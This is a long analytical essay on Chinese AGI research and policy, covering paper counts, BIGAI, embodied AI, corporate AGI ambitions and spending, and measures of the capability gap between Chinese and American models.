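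Two of the study's checks on itself are weaker than they look. The most prolific authors were people the team had already identified as leading figures in earlier work, and it took their appearance as further support. In 2022 the team had also named 20 organisations as having an AGI focus, and 17 of them appeared in the new collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each, against 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. But some of this agreement was bound to appear, because the team had searched for papers by scientists from its earlier research and looked through the websites of AI institutes.

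### Do five Beijing institutions produce 70 percent of the papers?

CSET also states in its study that five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection. Its table lists 153 papers for Peking University, 139 for Tsinghua, 152 for the Institute of Automation, 104 for the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 39 for BIGAI, which add up to exactly 587. CSET therefore seems to have added the five counts, so a paper with authors from both Peking University and BIGAI would count twice.

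Papers from more than one institution must be common. The 370 institutions average 3.9 papers each, which adds up to about 1,440, but there are only 850 papers, so the average paper has 1.7 institutions. The five institutions also share staff. Xu Bo directs the Institute of Automation and is dean of the AI school at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Yang Yaodong works at both BIGAI and Peking University.

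The true share is at most 69 percent (587 divided by 850, before rounding up). As an illustration only, if papers from the five overlapped at the average rate of 1.7, they would amount to about 345 separate papers, or 41 percent. Anyone with the spreadsheet could quickly find the real figure.

Beijing would still come first after any plausible correction, but its lead may not be specific to AGI. In a 2022 study by Hannas and colleagues, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua ranked first and third for AI papers of all kinds in Chinese journals in 2020. A city with so much of the country's AI research would probably have much of its AGI research too.

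### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

BIGAI's place in the table shows another limit of counting papers. It is the institution in China most openly devoted to AGI, but it came ninth, one paper ahead of Dalian University of Technology. It opened in 2020, so it could publish in only about two of the five years counted, and it is much smaller than a university.

The science ministry and the city of Beijing back BIGAI. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu (Zhu Songchun in Chinese order), ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years before returning to China. This explains why Chinese authors in the 2023 data claimed 28 affiliations with that university and no more than six with any other foreign institution. According to Hannas and colleagues, BIGAI planned to employ a thousand researchers and was the first state AI facility in China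 with "AGI" in its name. In October 2022 it began hosting the country's only national key laboratory for general AI.

The language models behind chatbots learn a simple task, predicting the next word, from a huge amount of text. Zhu calls this "big data, small task" and wants the reverse, "small data, big tasks", meaning a system that learns from little data, handles tasks nobody has defined for it and sets some of its own. He thinks such a system needs built-in values to give it reasons to explore and to keep its behaviour acceptable. BIGAI's experimental version is Tong Tong, a simulated child that develops in stages by interacting with a virtual environment.

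The institute is the programme's clearest example of a Chinese state body whose declared purpose is AGI. Its founding documents, staff and laboratory status are better evidence of effort towards AGI than its 39 papers, though none of this shows that Zhu's approach works.

### From a collection of papers to a monitoring system

The 850 papers were meant to be part of a larger effort to monitor Chinese work on general AI. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues had already described three routes to general AI in China: machine learning with large amounts of data and compute, brain-inspired research, and brain-computer interfaces. They listed ten organisations for each route, with the Institute of Automation appearing twice. They also began to build a "watchboard", a database of people, institutions and the links between them, along with a list of 100 to 200 keywords. Software would regularly search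 journals, news and websites for these keywords and alert an analyst when something new appeared.

The team reported two trials and called one a success. An earlier survey of AGI projects around the world had dropped Xiamen University after its "artificial brain" project ended. The team found that the university now had a new AI institute with links to large technology companies, and a professor who had described one technical problem as the key to AGI. They did not find a major AGI programme, but called this probably "a distinction without a difference". That is too generous, because the search is a weak test if finding a programme confirms the suspicion and not finding one makes no difference.

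The other trial failed, and the team deserves credit for publishing it. Wuhan University's information management school ranked first in China for AI papers in 2015 and second in 2020, when it published 1,249. The national science foundation also gave brain-mapping researchers in the city two unusually large grants, of about $10.2 million and $2.8 million, which the team noticed but treated as outliers. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform", which the team also missed at first.

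*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects in the same high-tech zone in Wuhan. In one, the Institute of Automation and Huawei are bringing AI into the city's industry, mainly through a large model called Zidong Taichu. In the other, an institute led by Peking University, with Zhu as its chief scientist, is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people for predicting how a real one would respond to policies. Its developers also expect it to help manage crowds and warn of trouble. According to Hannas and colleagues, the developers of both projects believe that AI will learn from the human activity it helps to manage, become better at managing it, and in time develop into AGI.

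The authors predicted in 2022 that BIGAI would inspire copies, first in Shanghai and then in the provinces. Zhu's Wuhan institute opened four months later, so the prediction was fairly accurate for a forecast of this kind, although it got the order wrong.

The evidence that Wuhan is a route to AGI is much weaker than the evidence that something is being built there. Nearly all of it comes from the developers, local officials and Chinese newspapers reporting their remarks at forums. There are figures for computing capacity and customers (some 300 companies by September 2024), but no measurements of whether the simulator predicts anything correctly or whether running it makes any AI more general. A city government might want such a tool for traffic, planning and surveillance without caring about AGI. Hannas and colleagues recommend watching what happens if the project succeeds "or is seen to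 show promise", two outcomes that could be quite different.

### Did the programme prepare readers for DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American observers in January 2025. The 2023 study could not have included the company, which was founded that year. It is fairer to ask whether someone who had followed the whole programme would have been paying attention to the right things.

The 2022 list begins with companies that were training very large models. Baidu's had 260 billion parameters and Huawei's had 200 billion, while Alibaba claimed 10 trillion for its model. Hannas and colleagues wrote that this kind of AI received most of the resources in China, as it did elsewhere. A careful reader would have known that Chinese companies took language models seriously and that several of them talked about AGI.

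The programme's later report *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shifted the emphasis, arguing that leading Chinese scientists doubted such models could reach general AI by themselves. It appeared in the same month as DeepSeek's breakthrough. Zhu compared China's progress with the models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, thought that scaling still had a long way to go but that human-level AI would also need to be "embodied in the world". The report's list of ten leading institutions and companies engaged in this research does not include DeepSeek.

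The quotations are convincing evidence that these scientists had doubts, but the papers add less. The team found 78, rejected 15 as off topic, and highlighted 24 as examples of research on the weaknesses of language models. Several of the 24 are about making better use of language models, including one on more efficient ways to fine-tune them and a survey of how they learn from examples in a prompt. People who want to improve a technology study its faults, so such papers don't show that their authors want to replace it. The team also gives no count of Chinese papers that were optimistic about language models.

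Hannas and colleagues agreed with the sceptics. They wrote that language models lacked a core "reasoning engine", that techniques for making them reason step by step did not solve this, and that there was no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to emerge from predicting words. This argument is much weaker now that language models have become far better at reasoning. DeepSeek's model was an early sign of that improvement.

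A few months later, Hannas and colleagues drew several lessons from DeepSeek in the Wuhan report, including that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI, and that scaling up models may not be the only way forward. The second lesson is partly right, because DeepSeek got good results with less compute than its rivals. But it did so with a large language model, which is the mainstream approach. Its success supports the case for better algorithms within that approach and provides almost no evidence about brain-inspired AI or social simulators.

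The lesson about tracking is reasonable, though a lack of public information was not the main difficulty. DeepSeek described itself on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as a company dedicated to making AGI a reality. To anticipate DeepSeek, analysts needed to pay more attention to young language-model companies. The programme's focus on universities and state institutes, which publish most of the papers, made them less likely to do so.

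### Embodied AI and a better count

The programme's December 2025 report, *China's Embodied AI*, fixes some of the problems with the 2023 method. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts for five phrases, such as "embodied AI" and 具身智能 ("embodied intelligence"), kept papers with at least one Chinese affiliation and removed duplicates. Anyone with access to the same databases could repeat this. Tsinghua had the most papers between January 2022 and September 2025, with 43, followed by Peking University with 26 and Zhejiang University with 17. BIGAI was not in the top twelve.

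The number of papers rose from the second quarter of 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Some of the rise is surely new research, but some may be relabelling. The premier put embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report in March 2025, and researchers have good reason to use a phrase officials have just endorsed. A keyword count can't separate the two. There is still no comparison with other countries, although the team now recommends one.

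Proponents of embodiment as a route to AGI argue that text is only a second-hand description of the world. A robot that handles objects gets direct feedback when it is wrong, which should make it less likely to make things up. It also collects data that no website contains, and it can share what it learns with other robots, which then handle more objects and collect more data. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* compares this "closed loop" with the American hope that AI will speed up its own development by automating AI research. Wu Yongming of Alibaba has described much the same loop as leading to superintelligence.

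The link between embodied AI and AGI has some official support. In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards issued a guide that grades embodied systems in stages, the last of which, G5, is AGI. But most government documents on embodied AI are about robots, factories and industrial clusters. Wendy Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026), in *Embodied AI*, a report for MERICS, put growth and economic and military power first among the benefits that policymakers see, and add AGI with "possibly" in brackets. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment report with the same short title, write that leadership in the field could "in theory" put China ahead in a race to AGI, but they treat China's interest in the field mainly as a response to a sluggish economy and an ageing population.

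Hannas and colleagues are more cautious here than in some of their earlier work. They acknowledge that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI" and that it is hard to tell how much of the research will lead to more than better robots. They also say it is unclear how well Chinese developers can transfer skills from simulations to the real world.

Embodied AI is not much of an alternative to language models either. The industry ministry's 2023 guidance calls for a robot "brain" based on large AI models, and Beijing's robot centre uses large models to plan tasks. Pu Muming, a neuroscientist who expects humanoid robots to be one of the most active fields in the coming decade, says a language model can serve as the robot's brain. If the field develops this way, progress in language models would help embodied AI, and a country behind in language models would be at a disadvantage in embodied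 AI.

### The case for watching several routes

The team's strongest argument is that nobody knows how to build AGI, so a country that puts nearly all its money into one approach will be badly placed if that approach stalls. Hannas and colleagues call American research a language-model "monoculture" and warn that companies could struggle to switch. They point out that ideas from neuroscience have proved useful before. AlphaGo, for example, combined layered networks loosely modelled on the brain's sensory system with learning from rewards. They also compare the situation to solar panels, which China came to dominate after long-term state investment.

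When China invested in solar panels, engineers already knew that they worked and the task was to make them cheaply. Brain-inspired AGI is still a hypothesis, which weakens the comparison. In the survey that Hannas and Chang cite, 74 percent of Chinese AI researchers expected brain-inspired AI to lead to general AI, as did 83 percent of those who specialised in it. This shows that many researchers take the idea seriously, but specialists tend to believe in their own field.

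China's spending on these routes is also uncertain. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that alternatives to large generative models might receive 30 to 40 percent of Chinese government spending on AGI. He based this on the number of funding items in official documents, and said nobody knows the exact sums. Counting items gives a small grant the same weight as a large laboratory. In incomplete data the team collected for 2018, the national science foundation's typical grant for work on AI and the brain was about $118,000, whereas a single research park in Shanghai had a budget of $1.5 billion. The estimate also leaves out private companies, which pay for much of the work on language models.

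Even so, the effort of monitoring is small compared with the consequences of being surprised. Hannas and colleagues argue that good monitoring would also protect against false alarms, like the "missile gap" of the Cold War, and could reveal chances to cooperate on safety. These are good reasons to track brain-inspired and embodied AI, even if neither seems the most likely route to AGI. The case would be stronger if the monitoring covered language-model companies just as closely and included the same searches of American and European research.

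## Is China racing to AGI or concentrating on the use of AI?

Chinese scientists work on problems related to AGI, but China is racing only if it wants to reach AGI before the United States and gives up other things to get there sooner. Some analysts say China isn't racing and is concentrating on adoption, the spread of AI use through the economy. Others say it pursues AGI and adoption together, and a third group finds a mixed picture that is still changing. The first two views are more compatible than they sound, since a government could fund AGI research for decades without hurrying.

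### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." They argue that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods are promising but probably won't be enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it, but they do want AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation.

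Rinehart (2025) reached a similar conclusion from thinner evidence in *China's AI Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). He relied mostly on the official report of Xi's April 2025 study session, which state television summarized with the phrase "application-oriented". He also cited the 2024 meeting of China's legislature, where most delegates treated AGI as a distant goal, although some had called for an AGI "moonshot" the year before. But at the study session, Xi also asked for advances in basic theory. Zheng Nanning, the expert who lectured there, believes that AGI must be able to cope with physical and social surroundings, not just process data, according to ChinaTalk. The Politburo didn't necessarily agree with him, but it heard about more than applications.

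Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, relies more on what companies do. He finds that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. Many build models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, or store numbers less precisely to save memory. ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant operates apps by itself, and Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding abroad.

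Open-weight models fit well with the view that China is concentrating on the use of AI. A factory or hospital can use such a model for free and adapt it to its own work. As more developers build on the model, its maker can sell them support, integration and cloud services. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

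Companies also have other reasons to release their models. According to *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Alibaba released its models to win cloud customers, while DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has reportedly told investors that sharing makes the company more likely to achieve AGI. So an open-weight release helps industry adopt AI, but it doesn't show that the developer has stopped trying to build frontier models.

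The best objection to Chan is that a laboratory desperate to reach AGI, but short of chips and money, would also work hard on efficiency. Chan names both shortages as causes of the Chinese approach and says that Chinese companies are rushing to build world-class models. Their behaviour therefore fits a race under constraints about as well as a lack of interest in racing. His evidence about the government is stronger, because officials chose to direct state support towards manufacturing, health care and robots.

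### The case that China pursues both

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, have criticised America's narrow focus on AGI and praised China for putting AI to use. CSET replied that they were right about the United States but had missed half of what China was doing. It argued that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". China backs large language models, brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI.

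Like the Jamestown Foundation, CSET sees research and adoption as compatible. Embodied AI is the best example, because an official who pays for a factory robot that also collects training data supports both. CSET can also point to BIGAI, which "aims openly" at AGI.

It is harder to show that the state funds this research because it wants AGI. In an essay for ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian describes state-backed laboratories that interpret the AI+ initiative creatively to justify research on AGI, and academics who write reports on how AGI could help manufacturing or public data governance. Officials who fund embodied AI probably do so because the workforce is shrinking. If Qian is right, much of the ambition to build AGI comes from the scientists rather than from the state that funds them.

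CSET's reply defines AGI as AI that exceeds human cognitive skills in all domains. This makes its claim harder to support, because many of the projects it refers to could succeed without coming near that level. The reply also does not claim that China is racing, so a reader could accept all of its evidence and still agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke about urgency.

### The case that the picture is mixed and changing

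In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. He thinks AGI may never become as central in China as it is in Silicon Valley.

Qian largely agrees, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" means convinced that AGI is coming soon and will transform the world. She also suggests how the government's position might change. The new Five-Year Plan lists multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and Chinese scientists had already described such technologies as routes to AGI. Their ideas seem to be entering national plans, although the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

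This third position is probably the most accurate, but it is the hardest to prove wrong. It describes the picture as mixed and changing, which would fit whether Beijing announced an enormous AGI programme next year or dropped the subject. To be useful, the position needs indicators that would shift the assessment in one direction or the other. CNAS partly meets this need by recommending that the United States track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier models.

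Stokes also raises the possibility that AGI's arrival will be neither a discrete event nor observable. If so, a country that kept improving general models for its factories and offices might reach AGI without ever declaring it a goal. In that case, the distinction between racing to AGI and concentrating on use would matter less than most participants in the debate assume.

### What leaders believe

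In early 2025 an anonymous author in ChinaTalk wrote a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. They argue about leaders' beliefs, laboratories, investors, computing power and the lack of a central project. The author found the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government, but warned that the evidence could change quickly, as some of it since has.

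In this debate, leaders count as AGI-pilled only if they expect AI to surpass people in essentially all relevant areas within years, not decades, and think that this justifies very large investments. The Believer cites Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI and wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong". The Believer also points out that Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang after DeepSeek's breakthrough.

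The Skeptic replies that the industry ministry listed AGI with the metaverse in a funding round and asked for data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors. Liang's meeting with the premier was supposedly about the government's annual work report, which then promoted AI+ and AI-enabled phones. The Skeptic's best evidence is that Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before releasing it to the public. A government that expected AGI within a few years and wanted it first would probably have found a way to avoid the delay.

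The Five-Year Plan and the recent warnings about an intelligence explosion make it harder to argue that Chinese officials ignore AGI, but they don't show that any top leader expects it soon. On this test, the evidence in 2026 still favors the Skeptic's view, though less strongly than before.

### What company leaders want

DeepSeek has the clearest commitment to AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company put AGI ahead of maximizing profit and would probably keep its best models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), a transcript dated 20 May 2026, sets out his roadmap. He says models have learned to reason step by step and are now becoming agents that carry out tasks. He expects continual learning next, then models that improve themselves, and finally embodied AI.

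Continual learning matters because current models don't accumulate experience as people do, so users have to give them the full context for a task. According to now財經's *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化*, Liang expects that a model without this limit could do far more human work, including AI research, and so speed up the development of its successors.

The published transcript came from a PDF that circulated online, which someone had produced with speech recognition and AI editing. According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily cited verification from an institution involved in DeepSeek's investment, but DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the record. The main points are probably reliable, though the exact wording may not be. They are also credible because a founder who wanted only to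 please investors would be unlikely to tell them that profit came second.

**Zhipu**, now also called Z.ai, has moved in the same direction. In June 2026, one of its technical leads told reporters, "Our mission is to obtain AGI" (The Standard, *After Anthropic shutdown, China's Z.ai closes frontier gap*). The company was planning a share listing in Shanghai, so it had a reason to sound ambitious. The following month, its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in an internal memo that AGI would take priority over short-term commercialization. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* lists his four aims, including safety constraints that grow with the models' abilities and models that train themselves by playing against other AI. By November, he was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces it, as a critical path to AGI and warning of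 new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*).

These roadmaps complicate Qian's account of a distinctively Chinese route to AGI through the slower "closed loop" of learning from the physical world. Liang now puts robots last, after AI has begun to accelerate AI research. On this point he is closer to Silicon Valley than to many Chinese academics.

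**Alibaba** presents AGI partly as a business opportunity. In early 2025 its CEO, Wu Yongming, defined AGI as able to perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities. He reasoned that because wages make up half of global GDP, AGI would create the world's largest industry. At a September 2026 conference where he also unveiled a new AI chip, he said that machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking (Yicai Global, *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*, 2026). He may well believe this, but Alibaba also has a commercial interest in the prediction, because it sells the computing power that thinking machines would need in large amounts.

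**Tencent's** leaders explain their spending mainly through products. The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* reports that Pony Ma, the chief executive, attributed faster cloud growth in the third quarter of 2026 to WorkBuddy, the company's AI office assistant, and to selling access to models and processors. Earlier in the year he had compared Tencent's previous AI efforts to a ship full of leaks, according to Boursorama's *Tencent : croissance ralentie du chiffre d'affaires au 3T* (2026). Martin Lau, the president, said nobody knew when AI products would become profitable because the industry was in a generational technological revolution, a view that does not require expecting AGI.

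**Baidu** is the most doubtful of the five about AGI. In the ChinaTalk debate, the Skeptic quotes its chief executive, Robin Li, as saying that the most powerful AI is "far from AGI" and that nobody knows how to get there. In November 2026 Baidu's head warned of an AI "bubble", according to a headline in The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Baidu has still increased its spending on AI products in recent years.

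A laboratory's statements about AGI can also be a poor guide to its work. MiniMax, which many in the Chinese industry regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that fed the records of its own work back into training and discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither organization called this recursive self-improvement, but Qian argues in a ChinaTalk essay that both are attempting it.

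### What they spend

The Skeptic's argument about investors is weaker now that Chinese investors are putting large sums into companies that say AGI is their goal. In early 2025, none of the major Chinese AI start-ups had a valuation above $3.3 billion, except perhaps DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. DeepSeek has since raised money at a valuation of about $52 billion. Z.ai's market value passed HK$1 trillion (roughly $130 billion) in June 2026, and in September the company raised around $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).

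The large technology companies are spending more too. Alibaba had spent 190 billion yuan of its planned 380 billion by the end of June 2026, according to *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026). The company has since announced a goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, up from the five or six that Goldman Sachs estimates it has now. Citi responded by raising its forecast of Alibaba's 2029 capital spending by 57 percent, to 282 billion yuan.

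Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. At that rate, it would spend about $49 billion in a full year. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that the company expects spending to stay near the third-quarter level through 2027 and then gradually fall.

American companies still spend far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion for 2026, an average of about $162 billion each, which is more than three times Tencent's current annual rate. Brookings puts projected American spending on AI computing infrastructure at over $2.8 trillion by 2029.

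The gap shows that Chinese companies are not matching the American effort, but this may be because they can't, so it is weak evidence of what they want. Tencent can buy few advanced chips, and it says the restrictions will lengthen the development of its next model. The totals also don't separate AGI research from ordinary business. Tencent's advance payments for computing power in the third quarter covered its models, WorkBuddy, AI features in its other products and cloud customers. American data centres also serve ordinary customers, so the $650 billion isn't a measure of spending on AGI.

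DeepSeek's staffing also illustrates why Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns against mistaking ambitions for achievements. The company hopes to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in AGI, according to Semafor. Qian points out that at the end of 2025 it had one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, a leading American laboratory. Doubling would bring it to a tenth of Anthropic's 2025 size.

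### Is there a central AGI project?

The Skeptic found no Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. People who expect a state race usually look for such a project. The state's earlier AI "megaproject" had spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. The Bank of China promised much more, 1 trillion yuan over five years (about $28 billion a year), but this covered robots, biomanufacturing, new materials and much else. Stargate, a data-centre project in the United States, was meant to spend $100 billion a year.

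The Skeptic also argued that China had enough chips for several very large clusters but had scattered them across small ones, many of them underused. A government racing to AGI would have concentrated the chips. This evidence is weaker now, at least for the big companies. The manager of Alibaba's data centres said in August 2026 that almost no chips there were idle.

The Five-Year Plan also gives central planners more say over where computing capacity is built. According to DigiChina, this is meant to stop local officials from wasting money on badly planned data centres, and the plan encourages companies to move to large public clouds. The stated purpose for now is efficiency, but more central control would make it easier to assemble resources for AGI later.

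Chan sees a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in China, but its goal is self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A state would need such a programme to pursue AGI, but also to secure supplies for its factories and armed forces. The chip programme shows that Beijing can mobilize on this scale for something it considers vital. It has not visibly done so for AGI, which is some evidence that it doesn't yet consider AGI vital.

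### Does company ambition count as China's?

Whether China is racing to AGI depends on whether the claim is about capability or the leadership's intentions. Ownership hardly matters for capability, because if DeepSeek built AGI, the Party would have many ways to influence what the company did next. A company's ambition is weak evidence of the leadership's intentions, although state funding makes the two harder to separate. State-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, and public bodies use its models widely, but a government can fund a company and buy its products without sharing its founder's goal.

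Many people who argue about the race judge the two countries by different standards. When American commentators say that the United States is racing to AGI, they mostly mean OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. By that standard, DeepSeek and Z.ai are racing too, though with much less money, so the race is no longer only among American companies. If only government programmes count, the case that either country is racing is much weaker. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found the Trump administration more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor.

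### What would count as proof of a state race?

The ChinaTalk debate named two signs that would suggest a change. One was the government or major investors radically centralizing resources, and the other was a new tone in their public statements. Investors have put in much more money since then, but it has gone to several rival companies. Official statements have changed a little. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke would presumably also look for evidence that AGI had become a national target or received a dedicated investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

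On the view that China pursues both AGI and the use of AI, state-backed institutes that openly aim at AGI are enough to show that it pursues AGI. Showing that it is racing would take stronger evidence, such as officials moving money and chips from adoption to AGI, or exempting AGI laboratories from rules that slow other companies. The view would be weaker if the government told BIGAI and similar institutes to concentrate on commercial robots, because CSET would then have a harder time arguing that state support for AGI was undiminished.

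In July, laboratory leaders at the World AI Conference reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Chinese ministries proposed export licences in October, but even if these led laboratories to do so, they would not clearly show that China is racing to AGI. A government might restrict open-weight models to protect a lead in a race, but it might also be worried about misuse or want to protect a valuable export.

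Secrecy makes all of this harder, since a state that was racing might hide it. How much the absence of a visible project proves depends on how likely outsiders would be to notice one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent probability that China has a central AGI project. If outsiders would detect such a project 80 percent of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 5 percent. If they would detect it only 20 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 17 percent. (These numbers are purely illustrative.)

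The chance of detection depends heavily on the laboratory's size. According to the transcript of Liang's meeting, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, according to Chan, a tenth of which would be 75,000. The two kinds of chip are not directly comparable, but the state could plausibly set aside enough for a laboratory of DeepSeek's size without outsiders noticing. Chip shortages at companies wouldn't reveal this, because American export controls already explain them.

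A project on the scale of the largest American ones would be much harder to hide. It would need hundreds of thousands of chips, gigawatts of power and many of the country's best AI researchers, who would have to leave their companies or stop publishing. The lack of such signs is therefore fairly good evidence against a project of that size, but poor evidence against a small one.

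## How far behind are Chinese models, and how is the gap measured?

DeepSeek and Z.ai say they want to build AGI. Whether they could do so before an American company depends partly on how good their models are now. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. The range is wide because assessors use different tests and compare different models.

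### Calculating a gap in months

The gap is the time between a Chinese model's release and the earlier release of the first American model that scored at least as high. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the data needed to calculate it. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 6 November 2025, scores 145.05. The first American model to reach that level was OpenAI's o3, which scores 146.76 and came out on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was therefore 204 days, or 6.7 months, behind.

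Small changes to the inputs give very different answers:

| Change to the calculation | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 months |
| Count from o3's announcement on 20 December 2024 | 10.5 months |
| Use Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (25 July 2025, score 145.26) as the Chinese model | 3.3 months |
| Give Kimi K2 Thinking the top of its confidence interval, 146.99 | 3.9 months |
| Measure on 31 December 2025, assuming no better Chinese model by then | 8.5 months |

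The Qwen figure is the best estimate of how long China took to catch up with o3, because Alibaba had already matched o3 in July and Kimi K2 Thinking did not improve on Alibaba's score. But the gap is smallest on the day of a strong Chinese release and then grows by a day every day until the next one. In the confidence interval case, o3's score is slightly too low to count as a match, so the first match is Grok 4, which xAI released in July, and a difference of less than two points on the index shortens the gap by almost three months.

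The choice of test matters just as much. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, and found it level with the American frontier in mathematics but at least five months behind in software engineering. On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, the model scored 93.1 percent, ahead of the 91.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, which was three months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, it scored 56.2 percent, well below the 66.7 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4, which was more than five months old.

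### DeepSeek's releases and what later tests found

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in late December 2024 and R1, which reasons step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, based on scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows V3 trailing the frontier by 9.8 months, the widest gap it records. R1, by contrast, came four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, and Nvidia's share price fell by almost 20 percent. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

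Many observers concluded that China had nearly caught up, which was fairly accurate for January 2025. R1 scores 139.33 on Epoch's index, less than two points below o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days later. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong analyzing 17 tests, also found that the gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest around then.

Contrary to expectations, DeepSeek did not keep closing the gap with American models. Its V3.2 model scored 144.60 in December 2025, about five points above R1. Over roughly the same period, the best American score rose 13 points, from o3-mini to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Other Chinese companies, especially Alibaba and Moonshot, did as well as DeepSeek or slightly better, but none matched the American gain.

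In September 2025 CAISI published tests of R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. An American model of similar ability also cost 35 percent less to use, so DeepSeek had lost the price advantage that impressed people in January. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". That was a little unfair to R1, because the comparison included GPT-5, which was more than six months newer.

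In CAISI's tests, R1 was good at exam questions but poor at working through long practical tasks, which are much of what companies now pay for. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, R1 scored 87.5 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent. On SWE-Bench Verified, R1 scored 25.4 percent and GPT-5 scored 63.0 percent.

### Estimates by Epoch, CAISI and Artificial Analysis

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index in that period was American. Its more recent estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, and in May 2026 it put that gap at four months, or 8 points on the index.

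CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

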